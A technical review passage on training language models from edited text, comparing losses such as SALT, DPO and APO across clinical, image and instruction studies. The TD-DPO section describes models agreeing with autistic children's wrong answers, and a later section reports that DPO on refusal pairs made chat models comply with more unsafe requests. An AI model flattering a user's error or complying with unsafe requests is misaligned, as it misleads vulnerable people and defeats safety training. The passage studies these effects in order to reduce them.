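Developers of language models nevertheless adopted rankings widely, often without checking them in this way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that well-known work on summarisation had promoted learning from rankings whose reliability nobody had evaluated.

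## Training on the changed words

Kreutzer and colleagues trained on corrected translations without the drafts. If a developer keeps both the draft and the correction, a program can compare them to find the changed words, so nobody has to mark the errors separately. The loss can then treat the changed words differently from the rest.

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, tried this on clinical notes. The company Abridge had trained a small model, T5-small, to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors recorded their appointments with an app, the model drafted the notes, and doctors or scribes corrected the drafts as part of their ordinary work, with no instructions about how to edit. The researchers collected 215 of these notes from 10 physicians and trained on 70 of them. Those 70 notes yielded 1,279 triplets, each containing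 a piece of conversation, the model's summary of it and the edited summary.

Most edits were light, changing about 6% of the tokens on average. In two conversations the doctor asked about chest pain, and both times the model wrote only "chest pain". The edited notes read "Confirms chest pain" in one case and "Denies chest pain" in the other.

### Kept, removed and added words

Sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT) aims to make a model less likely to produce words that the editor removed and more likely to produce words that the editor kept or added.

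SALT first lines up the two texts using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists have used since 1970 to compare proteins. The algorithm looks for the best overall match between two sequences and leaves gaps where one has something the other lacks. SALT then labels each token. In the paper's example, the model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily", and the editor changed it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

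| Draft | patient | takes | one | aspirin | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | kept | changed | changed | kept | changed |
| Aim | more likely | less likely | less likely | more likely | less likely |

| Edited text | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | kept | changed | changed | changed | changed | kept |
| Aim | more likely | more likely | more likely | more likely | more likely | more likely |

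The second step is to choose a loss for each token. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ in its context, the loss for a token that should become more likely is $-\log p_t$, as in SFT. For a token that should become less likely, it is $-\log(1-p_t)$, the unlikelihood loss. With equal weights, the aims amount to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{draft, kept}} \log p_t \;-\sum_{\text{draft, changed}} \log(1-p_t) \;-\sum_{\text{edited text}} \log p_t$$

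Kreutzer and colleagues' negative weights could keep pushing a word's score down indefinitely, but the unlikelihood loss avoids this. In the Everest example, its downward push on the score for 1954 starts at 0.6 and shrinks to 0.01 once that year's probability has fallen to 0.01.

The equations printed in the paper don't match its stated aims. They apply the unlikelihood loss to the changed words in the edited text, which would make "doesn't want to take" less likely. An appendix also gives the removed words a weight of −1, which turns the unlikelihood loss into a reward. If every changed word had that weight, the added words would become more likely, as intended, but so would the removed ones.

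The mistake is probably in the write-up, not the experiments. The paper elsewhere describes SALT as combining likelihood training on the edited text with unlikelihood training on the draft. The trained model also used words removed by editors about 5% less often than a model trained only on the edited text, which is consistent with the stated aims.

Even when it works as intended, the method treats each word separately. It makes "one" and "daily" less likely, although the dose may have been right and the editor may have deleted it only because the patient refused the drug. It also makes "aspirin" more likely after "patient takes one", a phrase the editor rejected.

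### Old notes and new notes

The researchers compared SALT with SFT on the edited text alone. The scores below measure overlap with the reference notes in single words (ROUGE-1) and in medical terms. The original notes are the kind the model was trained on before it was trained on any edits.

| Further training | Edited notes: words | Edited notes: medical terms | Original notes: words | Original notes: medical terms |
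|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.07 | 48.97 |
| SFT | 57.77 | 61.02 | 34.27 | 46.45 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 62.13 | 34.79 | 47.06 |
| SFT, with old examples | 59.57 | 62.52 | 35.55 | 48.25 |
| SALT, with old examples | 60.43 | 63.44 | 36.26 | 48.69 |

SALT did slightly better than SFT on the edited notes, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Both made the model worse at the original notes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in some old training data, and the researchers added one old example for every two new ones. For SFT, this improved word overlap on the edited notes by 1.8 points, about three times as much as switching to SALT did.

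For the last row of the table, the researchers applied SALT to the old examples too. They had the model summarise the old conversations and treated the existing human summaries as edits of its output, which they call "imitation edits". The two texts differed in 46% of their tokens, but many of these differences must have been harmless variations in wording. The researchers reduced the figure to 19% by ignoring isolated one-token differences and discarding the examples with the most changes, about a fifth of the data. With this addition, the model regained its original score for word overlap and nearly regained its score for medical terms.

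### SALT against DPO

Yao and colleagues also used DPO to train a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the same edits. The last column shows how often training raised the edited summary's probability by more than the draft's.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.1 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 37% |
| SALT | 39.4 | 21.5 | 32.0 | 59% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.1 | 48% |
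| DPO, β = 0.5 | 37.2 | 19.1 | 29.1 | 53% |

SALT came first on every measure. The researchers' claim that DPO also beat SFT is true only for some measures. With β at 0.5, DPO did worse than SFT on all three measures of the text.

This result is weak evidence against DPO in general. DPO directly trains a model to order pairs correctly, so a score near 50% suggests that the training did not go well, although guessing might score below 50% because any summary the editor left unchanged would count as a failure. The researchers tried only two values of β, and the drafts came from T5-small, so GPT-2 was learning to avoid another model's mistakes. They blame DPO for penalising the whole draft when most of its words also appear in the edited version. This explanation can apply only to the words after the first change, because the contributions of the earlier words cancel exactly in DPO's loss.

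Neither method can distinguish a correction from an edit made for taste, and Yao and colleagues warn that doctors' edits contain both. *Actionable Feedback* uses a language model to list and classify the individual edits to each hospital summary. The prompt includes a warning that clinicians may introduce new errors, add information that the patient's records don't support, or change only the style.

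### Synthetic edits

Privacy rules make doctors' edits hard to collect, so *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to edit hospital discharge instructions for patients. For one dataset, the GPT models made good human-written instructions worse. For the other, they tried to improve instructions written by a small model. Both datasets paired a better and a worse version of the same text.

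When asked to do damage, GPT-4 made lighter and more harmful changes than GPT-3.5. In one set of instructions, GPT-4 deleted "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" from the symptoms that should send a patient to a doctor. GPT-3.5 made some harmful deletions in the same text, but used several edits to insert "Please", as in "Please You will need an INR checked in 2 days" (INR is a blood-clotting test). In a sample of ten texts, a doctor and two medical students judged 54% of GPT-4's edits harmful, compared with 33% of GPT-3.5's.

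The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the pairs with damaged instructions. Two medical students compared 50 of each model's summaries with those of a model trained only with SFT.

| Model and editor | Medical terms: DPO | Medical terms: SALT | Preferred to SFT: DPO | Preferred to SFT: SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3.5 edits | 32.82 | 32.03 | 62% | 44% |
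| GPT-2, GPT-4 edits | 34.76 | 36.47 | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 2, GPT-3.5 edits | 36.30 | 36.85 | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 edits | 36.82 | 37.51 | 60% | 74% |

With GPT-4's edits, SALT did better than DPO on medical terms, but the students' preferences were split between the two methods. With GPT-3.5's edits, the students preferred DPO for both models. Mishra and colleagues suggest that heavy editing makes the original and edited texts hard to align, so SALT rewards and penalises the wrong words. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5's edits were also less relevant to the patient's health, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

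The attempts to improve instructions worked less well. The three experts preferred GPT-4's edited version only 27% of the time, and GPT-3.5's only 33%. GPT-2 still improved on most measures after training on these pairs, but Llama 2 did worse than with SFT alone, whichever loss the researchers used. The researchers suspect that corrections to a small model's poor drafts were too simple to teach Llama 2 much. Given the experts' preferences, another possible reason is that many of the pairs were labelled the wrong way round.

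The paper's version of SALT's loss correctly makes added words more likely, but the sign on the term for removed words appears to be reversed, so neither paper has a formula that is safe to copy.

### Corrected image descriptions

SALT drops DPO's comparison between the two texts, but a loss can also keep the comparison and give the changed words more weight. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this for Muffin, a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. People corrected the wrong parts of about 1,400 of its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The most common errors were invented or misidentified objects.

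The researchers replaced the log-probability in DPO with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\to\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, this weighting raises the corrected tokens' share from 8% in an ordinary average to 29%. Dividing by $N$ keeps answers from scoring differently just because of their length.

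The trained model made errors in 55.5% of its answers on a test that people graded. LLaVA-RLHF, a rival whose developers had collected 10,000 human preferences between whole answers, made errors in 72.6%. But the two systems also differed in their underlying models and training methods, so for a closer comparison Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with the 2,200 of the rival's ranked pairs that concerned invented content. About 200 corrected answers reduced errors as much as the 2,200 pairs did. At that ratio, corrections would use annotators' time better if each took less than eleven times as long as a ranking, but the researchers don't report how long either took.

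Some of this advantage may have come from the corrections fixing Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked pairs came from the rival's project. Training another model, LLaVA, on the corrections reduced its error rate by only about 6% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin.

The researchers ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time, and found that the extra weight contributed little. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

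| Version | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained only on ordinary questions about images | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Full method, but with plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Full method | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Full method, but with randomly cropped images | 59.6 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Half of the improvement came from training on human-written answers to ordinary questions about images, without any corrections. Adding the corrections with plain DPO reduced error by another 7.6 points, and the weighting reduced it by 2 more. The test had 146 questions, so those 2 points are about three answers. Plain DPO did better than the weighted version on numbers and equally well on objects. The experiment therefore supports collecting corrections much more strongly than it supports weighting them.

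(The last row concerns a different hazard. Cropping an image can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which teaches the model to describe things it can't see.)

### Newer models

The models in these three studies are several generations old. In the closest recent test, *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters not to agree with autistic children's wrong answers in practice conversations in Chinese. If a child says that apples are blue, a therapist should repeat or simplify the question instead of praising the answer. GPT-4.1 made minimal edits that turned bad replies into good ones or the reverse, and an expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training.

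The loss changes only DPO's term for the worse reply, multiplying the log-ratios of changed tokens by 2 and those of shared tokens by 0.5. A clinician judged how often each model avoided going along with the child in 182 test conversations.

| Model | DPO | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 92.9% |

These gains are larger than those from weighting in RLHF-V. DPO also had the side effect of making the Qwen model less likely to end its reply at the right point, and the weighted loss prevented this. After DPO, replies averaged 18 tokens and 4.1% of their four-word sequences were repetitions, compared with 8 tokens and 0.3% with the weighted loss. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the weights using the test conversations, which would make the weighted loss look somewhat better than it is.

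Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to concentrating on the words that matter, but the loss also trains the model towards the words shared at the start of both replies, much as SFT would. In plain DPO, those words cancel. Here they count fully in the better reply and only half in the worse one, so half their weight remains. That may have kept the model's language intact. It would also help explain why weighting only the worse reply worked better than weighting both, and why results got worse when the researchers reduced the weight on shared words to nearly zero.

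The experiment also tested whether the edits needed to be small. When the researchers didn't ask GPT-4.1 for minimal changes, the Qwen model's score, as judged by GPT-4.1, fell from 86.8% to 84.1% with DPO and from 92.3% to 87.9% with the weighted loss. Even the minimal edits weren't very small relative to the replies, which were only about 15 characters long. The two versions were on average 37% similar.

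#### Estimating which words matter

Ranked pairs don't show which words decided the judge's choice, so developers who want to give those words more weight have to estimate which ones they are. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to compare the two answers, and they give more weight to the words it attends to during the comparison. They report better results than existing preference methods on three chat benchmarks.

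In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) reduce the penalty on a token in the rejected answer if making that token less likely would also make the preferred answer less likely. They determine this from gradients, which show how training would have to adjust the model's parameters to make a given token more likely. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs. With their method, it averaged 41.99 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 41.02 with DPO. Two of the three earlier weighting methods they tested scored below DPO, at 40.91 and 40.52.

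Their formula always gives weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token gets a smaller penalty than in DPO. As with Lai and colleagues' loss, the improvement could come from the smaller penalties rather than the choice of tokens, but here the researchers checked. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the choice of tokens mattered.

The advantage was much larger at lower values of β, which let the model move further from its starting point. At 0.002, the lowest value tested, DPO's performance collapsed, while the weighted loss reached its best average, 47.82. Calculating the weights took 63 hours of GPU time, compared with about 40 for a training run. With an edit pair, a simple text comparison finds the changed words, but it can't identify which changes were important.

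*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe images without using corrected text. The researchers recorded which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images, so a program can check every description the model writes during training. Each part of a sentence gets its own score. When the researchers used common methods that give the whole description one score, the model learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer things.

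Qwen2.5-VL-7B began at 64.2 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, where higher is better. It fell to 51.4 with one of the whole-description methods, but rose to 70.0 with DPO on whole descriptions and to 78.7 with separate scores for each part. The new method also penalises parts of a sentence that mention no object, which discourages short or vague descriptions, so separate scoring may not account for all of the improvement.

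## Minimal revisions against judged pairs

The experiments on changed words started with a set of edits and varied the loss. To find out whether an edit pair teaches more than a ranked pair, researchers need both kinds of pair for the same prompts and the same model. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, created both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. They used the same 32,000 prompts to build four datasets, with help from GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model:

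- Revisions: Llama answers, and GPT-4-turbo improves the answer while changing as little as possible.
- Llama's judged pairs: Llama answers twice, and GPT-4-turbo picks the better answer.
- Other models' judged pairs: both answers and the verdict come from UltraFeedback, a public collection.
- Unrelated stronger answers: Llama answers, GPT-4-turbo writes its own answer from scratch, and the researchers record GPT-4-turbo's as better.

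GPT-4-turbo supplies the better text for both the revisions and the unrelated answers, so comparing them shows how much staying close to the draft helps.

GPT-4-turbo was instructed to make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, a user asked how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. Llama wrote that two were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three, but it also dropped Llama's closing question and added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

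The researchers measured how similar the two texts in each pair were. The middle column gives the tokens found in both texts as a share of the tokens found in either.

| Dataset | Shared tokens | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 43% | 1,108 |
| Llama's judged pairs | 39% | 1,258 |
| Other models' judged pairs | 18% | 1,203 |
| Unrelated stronger answers | 24% | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that the revisions gave the best contrasts "by a wide margin", but the revisions were only slightly closer to the drafts than two separate answers by Llama were to each other. They differed from the drafts by more than a thousand characters, compared with one character in the Everest edit pair. The experiment therefore tests rewriting within the same outline more than correcting single errors.

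### Scores by dataset and loss

The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, with SFT on the better texts alone, and with two losses of their own, APO-zero and APO-down. Unlike DPO, the APO losses also specify whether each text should become more or less likely. The researchers also tried a fifth loss, which never performed best.

Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Llama began at about 41% on both. The table shows the largest gain in percentage points for June, then August.

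| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
| Llama's judged pairs | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| Other models' judged pairs | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |
| Unrelated stronger answers | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

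The best result in June was a gain of 7.65 points from training on revisions with APO-zero, which closed 45% of Llama's gap to GPT-4-turbo. Training on Llama's judged pairs gained at most 4.65 points. With plain DPO, the judged pairs did better, gaining 4.00 points while the revisions gained only 0.55. But the same DPO-trained models were almost level on the August questions, so the June result exaggerates how badly DPO works with revisions.

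Each figure also comes from the best of 18 versions of a model, one saved after every pass through the data. The researchers picked the best version by its score on the test itself. Averaged over all 18 versions, revisions with APO-zero led the best result for Llama's judged pairs by 1.3 points in both June and August.

The 3-point lead in June amounts to about 30 of the 988 questions, and 18 of those came from one group, trivia. The judged pairs did better on the next two largest groups, exam questions and reading comprehension.

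In June, every loss that compared the two texts made Llama worse on the dataset of unrelated answers, so a strong author isn't enough. Yet in SFT, which ignores the worse text, GPT-4-turbo's own answers improved Llama more than its revisions did. The revisions therefore seem to be valuable because they can be compared with the draft, a comparison that a corrected text alone doesn't provide.

Two problems with the SFT results qualify that conclusion. The paper prints identical June results, including the standard deviation, for SFT on revisions and SFT on Llama's judged pairs, so one of them is probably a copying error. SFT on revisions also made Llama's answers about 6,100 characters longer on average, which suggests that the model often failed to stop and that SFT was a weak baseline.

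The judged pairs did better on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval. A language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and a statistical adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length. Llama's judged pairs raised the score by up to 7.63 points, and the revisions by up to 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this test less because it has no known right answers and the adjustment can fail when a model nearly always writes more than the baseline. These objections are fair, but judged pairs record what a judge likes, so it would not be surprising if they were better at teaching a model to write answers that a judge prefers.

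### How a preferred text becomes less likely

As in the Everest example, the words that open both texts of an edit pair cancel in the DPO loss. If $s$ is the shared opening, $a$ the better ending and $b$ the worse one, then

$$g(y_w) - g(y_l) = \big[g(s) + g(a \mid s)\big] - \big[g(s) + g(b \mid s)\big] = g(a \mid s) - g(b \mid s)$$

The drawback is that if training on the endings, or on other pairs, makes the opening less likely, the loss doesn't penalize the drop.

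Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Opening | Ending | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred text | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Rejected text | −3 | −6 | −9 |

The gap has grown by 7, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the preferred text has become about 7 times less likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). If the opening had stayed equally likely, the preferred text would have become more likely, and the loss would have been the same.

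When the preferred text loses probability, other texts must gain it. This does no harm if those texts are equally good answers worded differently. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the texts can also be the opposite of what the developer wanted. In each run, the researchers trained a model on one statement and one pair of single-word replies, which expressed agreement or disagreement. The table shows how far the preferred word's probability fell, averaged over ten runs.

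| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Probability of preferred reply | Opposite replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as one without a capital letter. The opposite replies gained probability when the two words in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

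Part of the explanation is geometric. A model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores another list for each word in its vocabulary. A word's raw score is the inner product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

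Suppose each word is represented by a list of two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for emphasis: "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −2). A step in that direction changes each word's score in proportion to its inner product with (−1, −2), which is −7 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the words' lists, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

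#### A similarity score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the same kind of calculation. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred answer to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

The researchers sorted existing preference pairs by score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the order. The preferred answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores.

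Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. Minimal edits could still cause it, because the test probably included few pairs in which one answer was an edit of the other. The pairs came from ordinary preference collections, where the two answers are usually written separately.

The formula gives two identical texts a score of zero, because its two terms are equal. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are averages instead of sums, as in the version that Razin and colleagues used to stop length from dominating, clearly different answers should usually score below zero and lightly edited ones close to it. This suggests a risk that DPO would do less to raise the probability of the preferred text in an edit pair than in a pair of very different answers.

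#### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model answered every request twice, and the researchers ranked a refusal above an answer that complied. When both answers were of the same type, a scoring model chose the better one. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

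After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests it had trained on, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on new requests were similar. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability to answers that complied.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

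The model wrote the responses in these ranked pairs independently, so the experiment isn't direct evidence against edits. The two refusals were alike in the respect that mattered and differed mainly in incidental ways, whereas a good correction changes what matters and keeps the rest the same.

#### Other explanations

Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement and how much it matters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair of full-length answers made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and suggests that displacement can arise when many pairs interfere with one another. Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-word answers show that displacement can occur without such interference, although their theoretical analysis shows that extra pairs can make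 it worse.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers also became less likely on test data. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), this need not be a fault. General instruction-following may require a model to spread its probability over a wider range of answers, and the preferred texts in a dataset are often ones it already considered likely. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in this kind of training. The danger is greater in safety training, where few answers are acceptable and the alternatives include the behaviour developers want to remove.

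### Losses that anchor each text

APO-zero and APO-down address what DPO leaves open. In the notation of the DPO loss, for a single pair they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta g(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta g(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta g(y_w) - \beta g(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero has a separate term for each text, and it raises the likelihood of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. In APO-down, the first term lowers the likelihood of the preferred text and the second widens the gap between the two, so the likelihood of the rejected text falls further.

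Lowering the probability of a preferred text can make sense if the model already writes better ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the winners score 8 out of 10 and the losers 6. A model whose own answers score 9 would get worse by imitating the winners, but it can still learn from what made them better than the losers. APO-down suits this case, while APO-zero suits datasets whose winners are better than the model's usual answers.

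The results mostly follow this rule. GPT-4-turbo's revisions were better than Llama's usual answers, and training on them helped with APO-zero and hurt with APO-down. In the judged pairs from other models, about 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama, and APO-down did best on that dataset, though only by 0.15 points in August. On 100 held-out pairs, DPO at first raised the likelihood of the preferred texts, as APO-zero did, and later lowered it, as APO-down did.

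APO-zero doesn't guarantee that the preferred text will rise. In the example where the opening fell by 3, its loss is −0.161, compared with −0.171 if the opening had not changed. Lower is better, so APO-zero penalizes the opening's fall, while DPO does not. The penalty is small because APO-zero also rewards the extra fall in the rejected text.

The loss also can't make up for a poor choice of pairs. The pairs with unrelated stronger answers should suit APO-zero under the rule, since their winners also came from GPT-4-turbo, but training on them lowered Llama's score in both June and August.

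This helps to reconcile D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' advice to use pairs with minimal differences with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct ones. Small differences make it clearer what the model should learn. But if the loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred text is than the other, the model can reduce it while making both texts less likely. The more the texts share, the less of the preferred text this loss protects from that drop. Edit pairs therefore need a loss that also keeps the preferred text likely, and the edit has to change something important.

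A further experiment suggests that a draft and its revision should stay together in training. The researchers split every pair into two separate examples, one good and one bad, and used a version of APO-zero for single texts. The best gain from revisions fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points in June and from 5.95 to 3.20 in August, while the gain from Llama's judged pairs hardly changed. Since APO-zero is a sum of one term per text, splitting the pairs mainly changes which texts are in the same training step. The opposing updates for the words that a draft and its revision share largely cancel within one step, but in separate steps each update may do some damage before the other offsets it. Each setting was trained only once, so the drop could also be partly due to chance.

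Other developers have since adopted anchored preference optimization. Hugging Face used it for the final alignment of *SmolLM3*, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

### Human edits in Llama 3

Meta also collected human edits for its Llama 3 models, but used them to add a third answer to ranked pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how much better the chosen one was on a four-level scale. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen answer by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix. The edited answer ranked first, followed by the chosen answer and then the rejected one.

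D'Oosterlinck and colleagues improved the losing text to create a winner, whereas Meta's annotators improved a text that had already won. Meta's edited and chosen answers form an edit pair in which both texts are good. Pairing the edited answer with the rejected one gives a larger difference in quality, but also all the incidental differences of a ranked pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues thought Meta was aiming more for higher quality than for small contrasts.

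Meta trained its scoring model and ran DPO using only pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. If "similar" refers to these quality ratings, the rule doesn't necessarily exclude small edits. It could keep a pair that differs only by a corrected digit in a drug dose, and discard one in which every sentence was rewritten with little improvement.

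Meta also made two changes to DPO, one of which was to leave special formatting tokens out of the loss, including the one that ends an answer. That token appears in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO trains the model to make it both more and less likely. The two effects don't fully cancel because the token follows different words in each answer. When the loss included these tokens, Meta's models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Lai and colleagues later had similar trouble when they used DPO on replies to autistic children.

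The other change was an SFT term for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the worked example, the log-probability of the preferred text fell by 2 while the DPO loss improved by 0.29. If the SFT term sums log-probability over the whole text, that fall adds 0.4 to the loss, which is more than the DPO improvement. The penalty is much weaker if the term averages over tokens, as it does in many implementations. Unlike APO-zero, the SFT term also always pushes up the probability of the shared opening.

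### Revisions without a stronger model

In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-turbo's words and knowledge entered the revisions, while the judged pairs contained only Llama's. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this imbalance by having a model revise its own responses that failed to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the examples that first taught the model to judge and revise. A copy of the model then searched for a successful revision, trying several changes at each step. The researchers used DPO with an SFT term weighted at 0.1.

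They give the example of a request for a story that ends with "The devil is in the details". If a model writes two stories independently, one may retell Little Red Riding Hood and the other Hansel and Gretel, and only one may have the right ending. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer one fairy tale as well as the right ending, whereas a revision keeps the story and changes the ending.

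The researchers tested this with artificial pairs. In one task, the model had to write a given number of letters, such as twelve *a*'s, in upper or lower case. When the correct answers in training were always in capitals and the wrong ones in lower case, the model quickly learned to use capitals but counted less accurately than when both were in lower case. In a story task, training on pairs of two different stories made the model less accurate than before.

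Removing the revised pairs from the full method lowered the strict prompt-level score by 2.6 points on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, and lowered the score on another instruction test by 3.1 points. The two responses in a revised pair were only slightly more similar to each other than two written independently (0.90 compared with 0.85).

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) addresses the same problem by changing the request. Suppose one answer meets requirements A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. A judge who counts requirements prefers the first, and training on that choice may teach the model to avoid E and F. The method reverses the requirements that the winner failed. For example, a limit of 100 words could become a requirement to exceed 100. The winner now meets all six requirements and the loser only one, so training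 on the pair no longer rewards failing a requirement, and nobody has to edit either answer.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses both kinds of pair for mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, ranking them cannot supply a correct answer, so the method pairs a failed attempt with a corrected solution. If both are right, the method discards them.

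### How large the difference should be

Studies of preference data often recommend pairs with larger contrasts, usually in quality rather than wording. *AIR* (2025) had a model score answers and found that pairs worked best when the winner scored at least 8 and led by 2 or 3 points. Pairs with smaller gaps were noisier, and pairs with larger gaps were too easy to learn. It also recommends pairing an answer from the model being trained with one from elsewhere, which is roughly what happens when a stronger model revises the trained model's answer.

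*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. A model learns nothing from DPO when the preferred and rejected answers are effectively the same, but once they differ enough, making the rejected answer even worse helps little. On this account, pairs with a large quality gap often work because their preferred answers are better.

One recent medical experiment favoured a wide contrast. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) trained a model to draft replies to patients. For each draft, AI models wrote an enhanced version with more content on a given theme and a corrupted version with some removed. The researchers compared all three pairings of original, enhanced and corrupted drafts, and chose the widest contrast, enhanced against corrupted, for their main results. Because all three versions came from the same draft, a wide contrast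 needn't bring in unrelated text.

#### Correcting one or two tokens

The revisions in most of these experiments were fairly long. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used much smaller revisions to make Qwen3-32B follow instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese before answering in English. An editing program or model finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from the correction, and the process repeats if necessary.

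The loss raises the probability of the replacement tokens and does not use the rejected ones. Unlike DPO's loss, it can't improve while the correction becomes less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text between edits.

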